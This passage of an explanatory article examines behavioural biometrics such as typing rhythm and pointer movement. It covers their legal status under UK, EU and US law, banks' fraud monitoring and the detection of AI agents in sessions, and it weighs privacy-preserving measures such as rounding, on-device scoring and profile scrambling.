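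A typing profile may contain signs of Parkinson's, but in the ICO's view, whether it counts as health data depends on whether the site intends to infer someone's health from it. A bank could therefore hold millions of such profiles without the law treating them as health data, as long as it doesn't intend to use them that way.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information if they are used, or intended to be used, to establish a person's identity. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. A site therefore needs written consent in Illinois to collect a fingerprint, but not to record typing rhythm. Neither law restricts banks much, because California exempts personal information already covered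 by a federal financial privacy law, and Illinois exempts the institutions that law covers.

EU payment rules, by contrast, encourage banks to collect this kind of data. Technical standards from 2018 require banks and other payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, taking into account what is typical of the customer. In 2019 the European Banking Authority accepted typing rhythm as one of the two factors that customers need to sign in or approve a payment. But the standards don't expressly settle how a bank can monitor typing in the background while complying with Article 9.

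A proposed Payment Services Regulation would help settle it. The European Commission's 2023 draft lists the customer's typical behaviour among the data that companies may use for fraud monitoring. Companies could also process Article 9 data where necessary, with safeguards, but could not keep the monitoring data after the customer leaves. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the regulation in November 2025. The 2018 standards remain in force until the new rules apply.

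### The case for collection and the objections to it

The best argument for collecting the data is that a password check at sign-in can't detect what a thief does afterwards. Behavioural monitoring may also help against scams in which criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves, which identity checks miss because the real customer is making the payment. BioCatch, which sells this kind of monitoring, says that one large UK bank used it to detect 75% of voice scam attempts and saved £500,000 a month, and that a US credit union cut its losses from one kind of impostor scam by 95%. Its figures don't include the number of honest customers whose payments were held up.

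Even if the figures are right, they don't show that a bank needs a typing profile of every customer. The ICO expects organisations to consider whether a less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Asking customers to approve each new payee on a registered phone would stop many takeovers without recording how anyone types. It would do less to protect a customer whom a scammer is persuading over the phone, so the case for behavioural monitoring seems stronger for scams than for takeovers.

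The most obvious objection is the lack of meaningful consent. Browsers don't ask visitors for permission before a page records their keystrokes, so visitors have no reason to suspect it. Someone who accepts long terms of service has hardly decided to let their bank measure how they type and move the pointer.

People also object to reuse of their data, and the Bing study shows how far it can go. Data from one bank may also affect a customer at another. In 2024, five Australian banks announced that they had joined a BioCatch network that warns the sender's bank about risky receiving accounts, judged partly from behaviour. These warnings can stop payments to criminals, but an honest customer wrongly flagged at one bank could now be treated as risky by others. Under the ICO's guidance, a vendor that uses biometric data for its own purposes, and not just on a bank's instructions, is fully legally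 responsible for that use.

The problem is worse at work, where people can't easily say no. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies* describes two pilots, with 38 and 19 participants, that looked for signs of stress in how office workers used their computer, keyboard and mouse over two to five months. An employer that records typing to catch intruders has similar data on every employee, along with a record of when each one started, paused and finished work. In the ICO's example of good practice, employees can freely choose between a biometric check and a password, but an employee whose manager prefers the biometric check may not feel free to choose the password.

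Security is another argument against collection. A thief who stole the site's typing recordings could have an agent replay the owner's rhythm, which a stolen mailbox wouldn't reveal. The owner can't simply choose a new typing rhythm, as they could a new password.

### Why the cost depends on the question

| Question | What the site has to store about the owner |
|---|---|
| Is this the owner? | A profile of their typing, pointing or writing, which it has to keep up to date |
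| Is the operator a machine? | Nothing from earlier sessions |
| Did a machine compose the text? | Nothing from earlier messages |
| Did the owner permit it? | A record of what the owner approved |

To check whether a machine is controlling a customer's session, a site can collect examples of human and agent sessions from volunteers, score the customer's session and then delete the recording. It may not need to record much, since two pointer measurements and a few yes-or-no features were enough to detect every agent session in the Munich experiment.

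Telling people from machines is also legally easier, because it doesn't identify anyone and so Article 9 of the GDPR shouldn't apply. But Article 4(14) defines biometric data by what the data make possible, whatever the site's purpose, so a recording detailed enough to recognise the customer may still qualify. The recording is personal data in any case, because it is linked to a named account.

A bank could test for machines in every session and keep typing profiles only for customers who want the extra protection, such as those with large balances. If it finds an agent, it can ask the owner to approve the payment, since the owner's typing profile would be useless for that session.

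Testing for machine input works only as long as agents are easy to recognise. Once agents can imitate human input well enough to pass that test, a site that relies on behaviour has to check whether the input matches the account owner's. Honest customers would then lose some privacy because thieves had become better at imitation.

Writing style is a partial exception, because a mail provider already stores its customers' messages and can build style profiles without collecting more text. But the profiles are compact records that anyone with access to them, including a court or a hacker, could use to search for the author of a text.

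### Collecting less, and what it costs in accuracy

One proposal is to calculate the score on the account owner's device and send the site only the result. This should be as accurate as scoring on the site if both use the same software. But if a thief signs in from another computer, that computer won't have the owner's profile, and sending the profile there would give it to the thief. A thief could also alter the software to report a perfect score. Scoring on the device is therefore most useful when the intruder is using the owner's laptop or phone.

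Coarser timestamps weaken detection only slightly if the site uses only averages. If the site rounds every key event to the nearest 100 ms, a single hold time comes out as 0, 100 or 200 ms, with a random error of up to about 50 ms. Averaging over 50 keystrokes divides that error by the square root of 50, to about 7 ms. For the imaginary owner in the section on typing rhythm, the spread in average hold time rises from 12 ms to at most √(12² + 7²), or about 14 ms. The stranger's deviation score falls from 2.8 to about 2.6, still above the threshold of 2.

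Rounding keystroke timestamps to 100 ms would reduce accuracy more for networks such as TypeNet, which use the timing of each keystroke, than for methods that don't. The size of the loss can't be estimated from the published error rates, because they rely on millisecond timing. A test that only distinguishes machines from people would lose almost no accuracy. Browser Use types about 65 keys a second, so six or seven of its key presses would share each timestamp, whereas a person rarely produces more than one or two in 100 ms.

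But rounding protects privacy less than it seems to. If the bank can still identify the owner from the averages, a data broker can too. Rounding would make it harder to work out a password from one recording, but someone with a hundred recordings of the same password could average away most of the error.

Pointer data offer a better trade-off between privacy and detection. A site could discard the pointer's position on the screen, which shows what the customer looked at, and keep only its movement. When Li and colleagues did this, the equal error rate for new impostors hardly rose, although the rate in the stock-trading game more than doubled. Discarding speed would also make owners harder to recognise. The site would have to keep some detail about movement to recognise the owner, and that detail may reveal a tremor.

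For typing, discarding the identity of each key is probably the most valuable step, because it removes the text. The deviation score doesn't need key identities, and Kaluarachchi and colleagues' profiles need only the rough positions of the keys, so a site could calculate these measurements in the browser and never receive the letters. More accurate networks use the key, since the usual time between "t" and "h" is little help in predicting the time between "q" and "p". No experiment described here measured how much accuracy TypeNet would lose without key identities.

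Short retention can make detection less accurate if it leaves few samples for each user. For 50-keystroke samples, TypeNet's equal error rate was more than three times as high with one stored sample as with ten, and IdentityMailer raised more false alarms for users with fewer stored emails. But deleting old samples as new ones arrive may not reduce accuracy, because old profiles are less accurate anyway.

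The ICO also asks organisations to consider deleting the original recordings once they have made a profile from them, which limits what a thief could steal. But a new version of the network can't use the old version's profiles, so without the recordings every customer would have to build up a new one.

A site can also protect each typing profile by scrambling it with a secret transformation that preserves distances. Hashing it like a password wouldn't work, because the new input would have to match the old one exactly, and nobody types the same way twice. As an example of preserving distances, the points (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 5 units apart. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 3) and (−4, 0), which are also 5 apart. A site could do the same with TypeNet's vectors of 128 numbers and lose no accuracy, because the detector uses only the distances.

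If each site uses a different secret, someone who steals two databases can't easily match the people in them, and a site can replace its secret after a breach. But a thief who also steals the secret can reverse the rotation. Transformations that discard information are harder to reverse but usually lose some accuracy. None of these methods protects customers from the site itself, which has the secret and can compare any new sample with every profile it holds.

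Customers can protect their privacy by disguising their keystroke timing before it reaches the site. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* considers this defence. But a customer who does this will look like a stranger, or possibly an AI agent, to a bank that checks typing.
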